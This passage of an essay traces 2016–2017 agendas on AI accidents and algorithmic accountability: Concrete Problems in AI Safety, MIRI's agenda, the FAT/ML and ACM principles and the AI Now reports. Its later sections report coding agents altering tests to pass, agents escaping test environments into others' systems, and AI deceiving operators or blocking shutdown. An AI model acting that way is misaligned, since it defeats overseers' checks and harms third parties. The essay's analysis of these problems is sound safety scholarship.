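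Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of cases but is judged on its performance in all of them. The robot might learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the owner's full verdict well, and later that visible dirt predicts that answer fairly well. It would also have a reason not to sweep dirt under the rug, since that would make the owner's answer an unreliable guide to the real reward. For a first experiment, they suggested a standard exercise such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts, to see whether the agent learns nearly as fast as with full information. Researchers could then try Atari games.

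In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei gave another example to Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. A person who finds a concert ticket on the floor will throw it away if the concert was yesterday and keep it if the concert is tomorrow. Amodei was optimistic that engineers could teach a cleaning robot such distinctions, but he thought human preferences contain a great many of them and that nobody would buy a robot that asks a question every two minutes.

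Exploration raises a different difficulty, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Common methods choose some actions at random, or assume that an untried action is probably good, and neither method checks for danger. This matters little in a video game, but a robot helicopter may crash. Its engineers can program it to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things might go wrong and engineers can foresee them, which they probably can't for a system that runs a power grid.

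Researchers had studied safe exploration more than any of the other four problems, so this part of the paper is mostly a review. The agent can experiment in a simulator or start by imitating an expert. It can also explore freely within limits that leave time to recover. For instance, a helicopter may dive if a trusted backup policy is known to be able to pull it out in time.

### A factory robot in an office

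Distributional shift was the problem Amodei knew best from his own work. He had built speech recognizers that did very well on clear recordings of Americans without a strong accent but terribly on noisy or accented speech. The systems were also often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system in a new setting to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can request help or act cautiously.

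In the paper's notation, p₀ is the distribution of the training data, p∗ is the distribution of the data the system receives in use, x is the input, and y is the correct answer. Suppose the cleaning robot has to judge whether an item on the floor is trash. Then x is the camera image, including the floor, and y is "trash" or "not trash". The engineers have plenty of labeled examples from a factory but only unlabeled pictures from the office where the robot will work.

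One approach starts from the covariate shift assumption, p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x). Under this assumption, the robot will see different things in the office, but anything that looks the same is equally likely to be trash in both places. If that holds, the engineers can estimate how the robot will do in the office from the factory data alone. They use importance weighting, which gives each factory example a weight of p∗(x)/p₀(x), or how much more common such a view is in the office than in the factory.

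As a simple example, the views can be sorted by floor. In the factory, 90% show bare concrete and 10% show carpet, while in the office, 20% show concrete and 80% show carpet. In 1,000 labeled factory examples, the robot makes 18 mistakes on the 900 concrete ones and 30 on the 100 carpet ones.

| Floor | Factory examples | Mistakes | Weight p∗(x)/p₀(x) | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 900 | 18 | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 4 |
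| Carpet | 100 | 30 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | | 244 |

The weighted figure shows that the robot would be wrong 24.4% of the time in the office, though its 4.8% error rate in the factory may look good enough. The engineers can also use the weights to retrain the robot so that mistakes on carpet count for more.

The estimate is unreliable when the two places have little in common. If only 1% of the factory had been carpeted, the 1,000 examples would include 10 with carpet, each with a weight of 80. One more mistake among those 10 would raise the estimated error rate by 8 percentage points. If the factory had no carpet, p₀(x) would be zero for every carpeted view and the weight would be undefined.

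More seriously, the assumption itself may be false. A sheet of paper on a carpet in the factory is usually trash, but an identical sheet in the office may have fallen off someone's desk. The weights don't correct this, and the engineers can't discover it from their data because they have no labels from the office. Amodei and colleagues considered this kind of assumption more worrying for safety because a system that relies on it can fail silently.

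*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses several alternatives. One is to train a system on many different settings at once, which one of its authors had found helpful in speech recognition. Another is to estimate how often the system makes mistakes on the new data, without trying to correct them. Even a system that cannot give good answers in an unfamiliar setting could then report that its answers are probably bad. All these methods need their own assumptions, for example about which errors are independent of one another.

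### Why the authors set superintelligence aside

None of the five problems requires a machine smarter than people. Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. Invoking these scenarios, they wrote, could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They thought it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems in modern machine learning. They didn't say that the extreme scenarios were impossible, and they drew several of their ideas from people who worried about them. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had written about low-impact agents in 2012, and MIRI had studied agents that tamper with their own rewards.

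In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real research. MIT Technology Review described this as Google's attempt to find a middle way in a debate where some experts thought talk of superintelligence was harming the field. Christiano and Greg Brockman gave a related reason in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016): many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, a question that a list of experiments answered directly.

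Amodei explained his reasons at more length to Baum that August. He had found the writings of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought-provoking. He had also found a fair number of technical papers on safety, but they were scattered and often specific to one application. He wanted something in between, about systems that people were building or would build within a few years. He described his disagreement with those who worried about the far future as "more tactical". He argued that scientists had made a lot of progress by testing an idea, seeing which part was wrong and trying again, and that nobody could do this with a machine that didn't exist.

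"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also had a purpose that wasn't stated in 2016. In a later conversation among the founders of Anthropic, who include Amodei and Olah, one of them, apparently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people at the time didn't take safety seriously. The aim was to collect problems that most researchers would find reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to get credible people from several institutions to sign. The speaker had talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. This recollection came years later, but it fits the 2016 text, and it means that the list partly reflects what skeptical colleagues would accept.

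By Amodei's account, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" succeeded. He told Conn that he had yet to meet anyone who thought such problems should be left alone, though authors tend to hear more from people who admire their work. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term risk, told a reporter that the paper came from "the right people asking the right questions".

### Fairness and five other "related problems"

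The other side of the boundary is near the end of the paper, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Amodei and colleagues listed six topics there, each with a question and a few references:

- Privacy: how to protect it when a system learns from sensitive data, such as medical records.
- Fairness: how to make sure that systems don't discriminate.
- Security: what an adversary can do to a machine learning system.
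- Abuse: how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others.
- Transparency: how to understand what a complicated system is doing.
- Policy: how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that research on topics outside its five main problems, including fairness, had "both urgency and great promise" and that many of these topics were closely related to accidents or overlapped with them. Its references on fairness include a paper on disparate impact in hiring, which shows awareness of work in algorithmic accountability. But it offered students looking for a project some 15 pages on the five main problems, with experiments to try, and only one line on discrimination.

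Security and abuse involve intent to harm, but discrimination can be unintended, as with the hiring tool that marks women down. When Amodei described distributional shift to Baum, his example was Google's photo software, which had labeled people of color as gorillas. He explained that many of the training photos had been of white people and that the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. He was treating a racist error as an ordinary example of one of the five problems, two months after the paper had listed discrimination as a related problem.

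He told Baum that he and some of his colleagues were very interested in fairness. He saw research as "a process of specialization" and was content for people to choose different problems as long as enough of them worked on each. This is a reasonable way to run a field, but specialists still have to agree on who handles cases that involve both safety and fairness. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised the paper for taking too narrow a view of how accidents happen.

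A passage on autonomy also affected which systems the agenda covered. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to become more important as systems gained direct control over the world, for instance in industry. They wrote that systems that only output a recommendation to a human user, such as speech recognition, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They were less sure elsewhere in the paper, warning that a classifier might give a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it, even though a diagnosis is only a recommendation to a doctor.

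### The objection that the hardest problems were missing

Most researchers who worried about very advanced AI were apparently pleased with the paper, but they thought the problems one can study in a 2016 system may not include the ones that will matter most. Yudkowsky had made the general point in March, before the paper came out, in a passage on the economics site Econlib (2016). He argued that people trying to get today's software to work, or to stop today's robotic cars from running people over, have no immediate incentive to solve the "bigger, harder long-term problems". Those problems don't show up in the same form in present systems.

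A month after *Concrete Problems*, MIRI published its own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It lists eight research areas and focuses on systems that are "increasingly intelligent and autonomous". MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), has a chart that matches the agenda's topics with those of *Concrete Problems* and of MIRI's older, more mathematical agenda. Of the five concrete problems, all but safe exploration have at least a rough counterpart at MIRI.

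Several of MIRI's topics have no counterpart among the five. One is "averting instrumental incentives", which means designing a system so that it has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources. Another is "mild optimization", which means getting a system to stop once it has done the job well enough, instead of using ever more resources to do it slightly better. The chart also includes a topic from the older agenda, how an agent can trust its reasoning about a more intelligent successor. Concrete Problems had touched on the first of these topics, calling the problem of an agent that blocks its own shutdown "interesting", but had not made it one of the five.

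MIRI presented this as a difference in starting points rather than a fault. Its older agenda began with the least understood long-term problems, because MIRI thought these would need the most work and were most likely to change how people saw the whole subject. *Concrete Problems* began with the long-term problems that apply most to present systems, because those are easiest to connect to existing research. In slides from around the same time, titled *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's new agenda, gave *Concrete Problems* a time scale of five years, the new MIRI agenda ten and the old one fifteen. He stressed that these were his own judgments. Olah probably would not have agreed with the five-year figure, since he had described the problems as long-term questions that were only "minor issues today".

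Amodei answered the objection by arguing that the distant problems are the near ones on a larger scale. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if a system far more powerful than people had side effects or hacked its reward, so studying those problems now should help explain the later danger. That is plausible for a robot that turns off its camera, because the same behavior would be easy to recognize in a stronger system. It is less convincing for deception, because a program that doesn't know it has operators can't deceive them, so an experimenter can't learn from testing it whether a more capable successor would.

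But MIRI had no systems of that kind to study either, and its researchers had to rely on mathematics to find out whether they were right. They evidently found the case for working with real machine learning somewhat persuasive, because MIRI announced that it would spend about half its research time on the new agenda.

### The five problems in late 2026

All five problems are still open in late 2026, although the agent is now usually a language model that writes software. Reward hacking has become the most familiar. Developers often reward a coding agent when its program passes tests, and some agents have learned to alter the tests or to write code that works only on the tested cases. AI companies have also disclosed that agents got out of their test environments and into other people's systems. If an agent does this to finish a task, it is a side effect in the 2016 paper's sense, with far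 worse consequences than the paper's example of a broken vase. Oversight has also become harder because agents can produce more work in a day than a person could check in a week.

The founder who called the paper a political project also thought its list hadn't held up well and that these were "not really the right problems". That seems too harsh on reward hacking and oversight, but fair about some of the details. In the same conversation at Anthropic, the founders recalled an old fear that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. Language models appealed to them partly because these models have to learn a great deal of implicit human knowledge. A robot controlled by one wouldn't need to put a wet mop in an outlet to learn that this is dangerous, and its designer wouldn't have to explain that people dislike broken vases.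 The robot might still knock over the vase if the direct route earned more reward, depending on how it was trained.

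## The accountability principles of FAT/ML and the ACM, 2016 and 2017

In July 2016, a month after Amodei and colleagues published their five problems, 13 researchers drafted the FAT/ML principles for a different kind of software, programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. The US policy council of the ACM approved a statement on the same subject in January 2017. Both groups wanted somebody to answer for what an algorithm does to people. The FAT/ML principles tell developers to ensure that decisions don't discriminate, while the ACM statement tells institutions to test for discrimination.

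### From seven principles to five

The 13 authors met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany that hosts week-long research seminars. Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016) dates their seminar to 17–22 July, starting ten days after the AI Now symposium. The organisers' report, *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)* by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016), says the participants were computer scientists, many of them specialists in data management, along with social scientists, data journalists and people from policy organisations. It lists all 13 authors among the 39 participants.

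One of them, Nicholas Diakopoulos, had organised a workshop at Columbia University in spring 2015, where about 50 people from the news media and universities discussed what companies might disclose about their algorithms. He sorted their ideas into five categories: the people involved, the data, the model, the accuracy of its inferences, and whether an algorithm is in use. He then offered a disclosure standard for discussion at Dagstuhl. The principles go further than disclosure because they also ask companies to give people a way to contest decisions.

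The version that Abiteboul and colleagues printed has seven principles, two of which were later dropped. One required developers to protect users' privacy, including in data "derived or inferred from information about them". The other required them to consider the ethics of human experimentation in advance, which would apply, for instance, to a website that shows visitors different pages to see how they react. The list had five principles by 17 November, when Diakopoulos and Friedler presented it in MIT Technology Review. The final text describes the two missing subjects as "well-covered elsewhere" but still encourages developers to consider them.

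Before the cut, the draft would have required a store that guessed from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant to protect that guess. The final text only suggests that people should be able to see the data a company stores about them and have it changed.

### "The algorithm did it"

Both versions of the principles start from the same premise. People create algorithms and the data behind them, so "there is always a human ultimately responsible" for a decision that an algorithm makes or informs. A company can't excuse a mistake by blaming the algorithm, even if the algorithm learned its rule from data.

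The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already raised this worry in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises them. First, many people may contribute to one outcome, so nobody seems responsible for it. Second, developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable. Third, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Fourth, software companies use their terms of service to deny liability for products they own.

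The premise rules out blaming the computer, but it doesn't settle which human is responsible. If a hiring tool turns away good candidates, a vendor's engineer may have chosen the data, a personnel manager may have set the cutoff, and a recruiter may have stopped reading the rejected applications. Each could then truthfully say that the others contributed to the failure.

Diakopoulos and Friedler proposed that the company appoint someone responsible for the system. This could be a member of the technical team who has the power and resources to change the system and whose contact details are public. They did not mean legal responsibility. A rejected applicant could contact this person, but the company's terms of service could still deny liability.

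The company might also appoint the wrong person. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after the autopilot shut itself off and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. The pilots were blamed, although heavy automation can weaken the skills pilots need in an emergency. An engineer whom a company names as responsible could likewise be blamed for a failure after her managers refused her more time for testing. Under the FAT/ML principles, companies state who has the power to change the system at each stage, which partly guards against this.

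Greene, Hoffmann and Stark make a broader objection in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, their 2019 analysis of seven statements of values for AI. They read the premise as a claim that poor ethics lead to bad designs, which lead to harm. They thought it equally plausible that harm comes from new tools interacting in unforeseen ways, or from large corporations that no democratic body controls. The premise doesn't strictly exclude either cause, since people also run corporations, but an official inside one company can't do much about either.

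### What a developer would have to do

Besides responsibility, the principles cover explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

The explainability principle requires that people affected by a decision be able to get a non-technical explanation of it and of the data behind it. Diakopoulos and Friedler gave the example of explaining risk scores to defendants and their lawyers, who could then challenge apparent mistakes. They thought even a "fancy neural net" might allow a meaningful explanation, and didn't accept that complicated models should be exempt.

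The accuracy principle requires developers to identify and record possible sources of error, so that they understand the expected and worst-case results. Its name is misleading, because it sets no minimum for how often a system must be right. The draft name, "Error and Uncertainty", fits better. Developers might check a random sample of their data by hand and publish the error rate. They might also run a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an uncertain input changes. A credit score is much less certain than it looks if a small correction to the applicant's estimated income moves it by 50 points.

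Auditability means outsiders can examine how the system behaves. The company would provide documentation, an interface through which other programs can send test cases, and terms of use that permit such tests. Diakopoulos had argued earlier that this need not expose trade secrets, just as car makers publish crash-test results without explaining how they engineered the car. The terms of use matter because vendors have used contracts to stop people from publishing test results and have taken researchers to court, as Matthews describes. Christo Wilson, one of the 13 authors, was suing the US government for the freedom to do this kind of research.

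Fairness is the only one of the five principles that concerns the decisions themselves. Developers must ensure that algorithmic decisions "do not create discriminatory or unjust impacts" across groups such as races and sexes. Diakopoulos and Friedler were more cautious in their November article, which says developers should evaluate any algorithm that makes decisions about individuals for discriminatory effects, then publish and explain the results. Under the article's standard, a company could find serious discrimination, publish the finding and change nothing, which would violate the fairness principle.

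Neither version defines discrimination, which the authors knew was hard to do. At Dagstuhl, Friedler and two colleagues had presented work on definitions of fairness that seemed incompatible. Solon Barocas and Michael Hay, two more of the 13, had joined a working group that kept returning to whether an algorithm's operator should correct for discrimination already in the data. According to Abiteboul and colleagues, the group recognised that it was repeating old arguments about affirmative action.

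### A Social Impact Statement for a hiring tool

The final text also has a template that was not in the seminar's report. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* proposes that developers answer 14 questions, grouped under the five principles, and document the steps they have taken. They would revisit their answers at least three times, at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and make the statement public when the system launches.

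Suppose a grocery chain builds a tool to score applicants for cashier jobs, and its recruiters interview only people who score above a cutoff. The engineers train it on the records of 6,000 past employees and count anyone who stayed for at least a year as a good hire. A short version of the chain's statement at launch might look like this:

| Principle | The chain's answer |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The head of hiring systems can change or suspend the tool. Rejected applicants can write to her, and a recruiter will review their case within ten days. If the chain stops maintaining the tool, it will switch it off and delete the scores. |
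| Explainability | Rejected applicants receive a plain list of the factors that lowered their score most and can correct the data. The training records cover only people whom managers hired, so they contain nothing about how the others would have done. |
| Accuracy | A hand check of 200 random records found 14 with a wrong leaving date, an error rate of 7%. In a realistic worst case, other chains buy the tool and an applicant whom it misjudges can't get an interview at any of them. |
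| Auditability | Researchers can submit up to 1,000 invented applications a day and publish what they find. The limit makes it harder for anyone to learn how to game the score. |
| Fairness | Among past employees who had stayed for at least a year, the tool put 18% of men and 20% of women below the cutoff. |

The worst case in the table resembles a real one that Matthews takes from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm could not find a job after applying to several large retailers that used the same test. He noticed that the test resembled the screening tests doctors had used to diagnose his bipolar disorder, and his father filed a class-action suit.

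The fairness figures would have looked worse before launch. Say the engineers tested the tool on 400 men and 300 women who had stayed for a year. The first version put 60 of the men (15%) and 81 of the women (27%) below the cutoff. Much of the difference arose because the tool deducted points for breaks in employment, which more of the women had taken to raise children. After the engineers removed that factor, 72 men (18%) and 60 women (20%) fell below the cutoff.

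The engineers found the problem because the template required them to compare error rates. But the template sets no limit on the gap between those rates, so the chain has to decide whether two percentage points are acceptable. Since the chain publishes its statement only at launch, applicants may never hear about the 27%. The chain also can't simply repeat the test afterwards, because it won't learn how long rejected applicants would have stayed unless it deliberately hires some applicants with low scores.

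None of the 14 questions is about whether staying for a year is a good measure of a cashier. An employee may leave early because the store keeps changing her shifts, and the tool would learn to avoid people like her.

The statement is also voluntary. Earlier in 2016, Diakopoulos had written that he was "enough of a pragmatist" not to expect companies to volunteer information that would seriously damage their image. He looked instead to regulations that compel disclosure, or at least routine audits of important decisions such as credit scores. The FAT/ML text provides for neither, so companies with damaging information to hide have less reason than others to publish a statement.

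### Systems that somebody will build anyway

The FAT/ML authors wrote for developers and product managers and assumed that the system would be built. Their template includes a "sunset plan", but only for managing a product's risks after active development has ended. Greene and colleagues found the same assumption in all seven statements they studied. The Toronto Declaration of 2018, which Barocas helped to draft, came closest to an exception. It suggested that companies consider not deploying a system if the risk of discrimination was too high or impossible to reduce.

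The blog post *Making algorithms accountable* called the principles "not rocket science, but useful" and shared their assumption that algorithms were "here to stay". There is a practical case for this attitude, because a product manager usually gets an assignment after someone else has decided that the product should exist. A manager who answered the principles' questions honestly at the design stage might also conclude that the project was a bad idea. Still, the principles could have listed cancelling the project as an option.

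The text gives pricing, employment and criminal sentencing as examples, and does not discuss autonomous agents or long-term risk. It covers algorithms that only inform a decision, including those that make the kind of recommendation Amodei and colleagues thought typically had limited potential for harm.

The FAT/ML document comes closest to the concerns of AI safety in a question about "realistic worst case scenarios" and how errors might affect individuals and society. A developer who feared losing control of a system could describe that fear in the answer. But the suggested steps, such as checking data and letting people correct it, are meant for a system that misjudges someone and would not help with one that resists being switched off.

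### The ACM's seven principles

The ACM statement came from a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability that the US council had approved in June 2016. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) gave four examples of concerns: whether job websites show more high-paying jobs to men, whether credit bureaus use prejudicial data, how social media sites choose news, and whether computer-generated reports used in sentencing and parole are biased against African Americans.

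USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), dated 12 January, is two pages long. The ACM's European policy committee endorsed it on 25 May, and ACM SIGAI reproduced the joint version, which has the same seven principles. The statement does not refer to the FAT/ML principles. UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017) lists among its September speakers both Diakopoulos, who had helped write the FAT/ML principles, and Jeanna Matthews, a Clarkson University computer scientist who had helped write the ACM statement.

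The two lists cover much of the same ground:

| FAT/ML | ACM counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Access and redress; accountability | FAT/ML has the company open a channel for complaints and appoint a person. The ACM has regulators encourage such channels and holds the whole institution responsible. |
| Explainability | Explanation | FAT/ML requires that decisions be explainable in non-technical terms. The ACM only encourages explanations, but wants them to cover general procedures as well as specific decisions. |
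| Accuracy | Data provenance; validation and testing | FAT/ML covers every source of error, including worst cases. The ACM requires a record of how people or machines gathered the training data, and rigorous validation of the model. |
| Auditability | Auditability | FAT/ML lets outsiders test the system at any time. The ACM requires records that an auditor can use when someone suspects harm. |
| Fairness | Validation and testing | FAT/ML forbids discriminatory or unjust impacts. The ACM requires routine tests for discriminatory harm and encourages institutions to publish the results. |
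| (none) | Awareness | The ACM wants everyone involved, including users, to know that such systems may be biased and what harm this can do. |

The ACM's wording is weaker than FAT/ML's on explanation but stricter on responsibility. An institution is responsible for its algorithm "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithm works. A bank that bought a scoring system too complicated for anyone to understand would be as responsible for a wrongful rejection as one that used a simple formula. Under the FAT/ML principles, the bank would probably have been expected to find a system it could explain.

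Neither list includes privacy as a principle of its own. The ACM council said that concerns about privacy, trade secrets or people gaming the system could justify letting only qualified and authorised individuals inspect the data. So if the grocery chain followed only the ACM's principles, it could keep its training records from the public and most researchers.

### Testing for discrimination without forbidding it

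If the grocery chain had found its gap of 15% to 27%, published the figures and kept using the first version, it would have broken the FAT/ML rule on fairness, assuming the gap counts as discriminatory. It would still have complied with all seven of the ACM's principles, because the council required tests but didn't say what should follow from a bad result. When the council issued the statement, its chair, Stuart Shapiro, conceded that following the principles "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms or biased outputs".

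The council did set a standard for results in its introduction, where it wrote that policymakers should hold institutions that use algorithms to the same standards as institutions where people have traditionally made the decisions. By that standard, if the law forbids a human recruiter to turn away good female applicants at nearly twice the rate of men, it should also forbid a hiring tool to do so.

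How much this protects anyone depends on the law. At Dagstuhl, Barocas had explained that US employment law might offer little help, because an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so the law, as he put it, "would appear to bless its use". The chain could argue that breaks in employment predict early departures, and it might then meet the human standard without closing the gap.

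Matthews later defended the council's approach, arguing that the seven principles were meant to make human oversight possible, not to provide "specific ethics for systems". People could then inspect a system and compare it with their own ethical standards. Cultures rank ethical values differently, and an international society of computer scientists would have had trouble agreeing on one ranking.

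Her examples suggest that oversight alone can prevent a good deal of harm. E-Verify, a US government system, checks whether people are allowed to work. According to an estimate that Matthews cites, legal workers lost about 130,000 jobs because of its errors between 2006 and 2016, and many of the errors happened because employers gave people no chance to correct their records. A working procedure for redress would have saved some of those jobs without anyone having to define fairness. In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped were told that the formula was a trade secret. When the state had to disclose the formula, it turned out to have basic statistical flaws and rely on incorrect data.

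But the disclosure in Idaho was forced, whereas much of the ACM's language only encourages. Matthews herself lists transparency without accountability among the common failures, since knowing about a flaw helps little unless someone has the will and the means to fix it. In its revision, ACM (2022) went further and told developers to assess a system's impact before deploying it.

### The mulching machine

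If principles mostly regulate how a company builds and documents a system, the company might follow them and still do something monstrous. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made this objection in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire for a conference on human-computer interaction. In it, they report on their work for an imaginary company that turns elderly people into food. The company's algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few friends, software picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them.

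"A Mulching Proposal" cites the FAT/ML principles and applies the wider field's values of fairness, accountability and transparency. It first audits the algorithm for bias. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender to be killed, but at most 33.3% of any other group, and only 0.7% of one. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups fall between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white men who are not transgender stays the same, so the system becomes fairer only by killing more people in every other group.

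Keyes and colleagues then improve the rest. The drone gives each person a list of the factors behind the decision and ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects can speak to customer services. The family has 30 days to appeal. The company can't bring back a relative it took by mistake, but it will provide another elderly person at a discount. The public can try the model on a website, and the company promises not to sue researchers who audit it.

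Defenders of the FAT/ML principles can reply that the machine does not satisfy them. The principles define accountability to include a duty to "mitigate any negative social impacts or potential harms", and killing people is a harm. The machine also selects people by age, which is a demographic category like race or sex. This reply is fair, although the template's list of eight characteristics to consider, from race to country of origin, omits age. The list only gives examples, so a careful developer could have added it.

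The ACM council can point to its introduction, which implies that an institution using an algorithm may not kill the elderly, because no institution where people make the decisions may do so. The council also presented its principles as consistent with the ACM's code of ethics, under which members are already expected to avoid harming others. Matthews's argument applies here too, because documentation and outside tests would show prosecutors what the machine does, though they don't make it acceptable. In the satire, nobody has the power to stop the company, so it treats the public's horror as advice on improving the service.

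These answers succeed because murder is illegal and nearly everyone agrees that it should be. The objection is harder to meet when a system is legal and people disagree about whether it should exist. Greene and colleagues describe such a case. After researchers showed that facial recognition often failed on people with dark skin, Microsoft promoted its efforts to make the technology work equally well for everyone. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked who would really benefit from machines that could reliably identify Black people, whom the police had long singled out for surveillance. A police force could meet most of the requirements on either list by naming a responsible officer, letting outsiders test its software and publishing error rates that were equal for every group. Hassein would then have more reason to worry than before, because the software would reliably identify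 Black people.

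## The AI Now reports of 2016 and 2017

The FAT/ML and ACM principles cover how to build and document a system that somebody has already decided to have. The second AI Now report, of October 2017, instead opens by calling on courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies to stop using a whole class of software. The first report, which came out of an event that the Obama White House helped organize, was milder. The second appeared almost nine months into Donald Trump's presidency.

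### A symposium on the near term

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council, also part of the White House, worked with Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker on the July 2016 symposium. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day in a closed workshop and then joined a public evening program. The organizers had given them primers on social inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics.

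Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present", according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016). She asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks. These questions arise even when a system does exactly what its designer intended. Latanya Sweeney, the director of Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, told the public session that elected officials, "not the technology itself", should control society's norms, as GeekWire reported.

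The full title of *The AI Now Report* (2016) ends with the words "in the Near-Term", which at the symposium meant the next five to ten years, or until July 2026 at the latest. A boundary like this moves as time passes, so a technology that seemed too distant to discuss in 2016 could come into scope simply because somebody built it.

Crawford and Whittaker's symposium was the last in a series of White House workshops, and the White House had already given "safety and control" its own workshop, at Carnegie Mellon University nine days earlier. The topic's absence from the New York symposium is therefore weak evidence of what the organizers thought of it.

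Most of the 2016 recommendations called for research, access and participation. They included broader access to data and computing power, updated fair labor standards, and better ways to measure whether a system is accurate and fair. The report also recommended that people be told when software has judged them and be able to contest the result. Its most specific recommendation was for the government to clarify that two laws, on computer fraud and on digital copyright, were not meant to restrict research into AI accountability. A researcher who uses fictitious job seekers to test whether a website treats women worse may be breaking the site's terms of use, and some lawyers thought this could be a crime under the computer fraud law. Christo Wilson's suit against the government was over this law.

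### Crawford's case against distant fears

Two weeks before the symposium, Crawford explained her priorities in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a *New York Times* essay. She wrote that warnings about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and were distracting from problems AI was already causing. One of her examples was Google's photo software labeling Black people as gorillas, which Dario Amodei described that August as an ordinary case of distributional shift.

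She also suggested that the neglect arose because the loudest voices in the debate tended to be affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced discrimination were being harmed now. Her argument may explain why a group overlooks a problem, but it has no bearing on whether very capable machines would be dangerous.

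That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo turned the complaint into a research proposal in "There is a blind spot in AI research". The blind spot was the lack of an agreed method for assessing how AI systems affect populations over time. Companies complied with the law and fixed problems as they came up, designers tried to build good values into their products, and philosophers discussed whom a driverless car should hit. Crawford and Calo thought none of this was enough and proposed a "social-systems analysis", in which researchers study a system's effects on everyone concerned, at every stage from its conception to its regulation.

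One of their cases was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals routinely sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the program learned that they did well but not why. Amodei and colleagues could have called this an accident, since the designers wanted to protect such patients. A social-systems analysis would start with the hospitals' routine, which explains why the records were misleading.

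Crawford and Calo had good reason to say that systems already in use needed more study. Their claim that fears about future AI distracted from this work is harder to support. The two main AI safety institutes were so small in 2014 that accountability researchers could not have gained much from their budgets, although Elon Musk's gift the following year was a larger sum. Press coverage, such as that of the 2015 open letter, is a better example of distraction.

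Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the claim on the public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias. This is good evidence of public opinion, but it is little evidence of what researchers study or what foundations fund.

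People concerned about long-term risk mostly replied that nobody had to choose between near-term and long-term problems. Amodei said that researchers specialize. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge centers on AI and on existential risk, called the split a mistake because work on one kind of problem can help with the other.

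Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the two labels conflate several questions: how capable the systems are, how soon their effects will come, how certain those effects are and how extreme. In the 2017 AI Now report, for example, Campolo and colleagues described a long-term effect of near-term technology when they warned that the gap in power between institutions that collect data and the people who supply it might soon become "very hard to reverse".

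These replies don't help a foundation with money for only one project. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had asked only for a modest investment in long-term safety. Crawford could have accepted that and still wanted much more investment in the problems she described.

### Four themes and ten recommendations after the election

The 2017 report covers four themes: labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Healthcare no longer has its own theme but still appears in the examples. Rights and liberties was a new theme, which Campolo and colleagues linked directly to Trump's election and the rise of populist movements elsewhere. Crawford and Whittaker's opening talk, which the institute published as *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), has a part called "Governance Gaps Under Trump".

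The ten recommendations, in short form, are:

1. Core public agencies should stop using "black box" systems.
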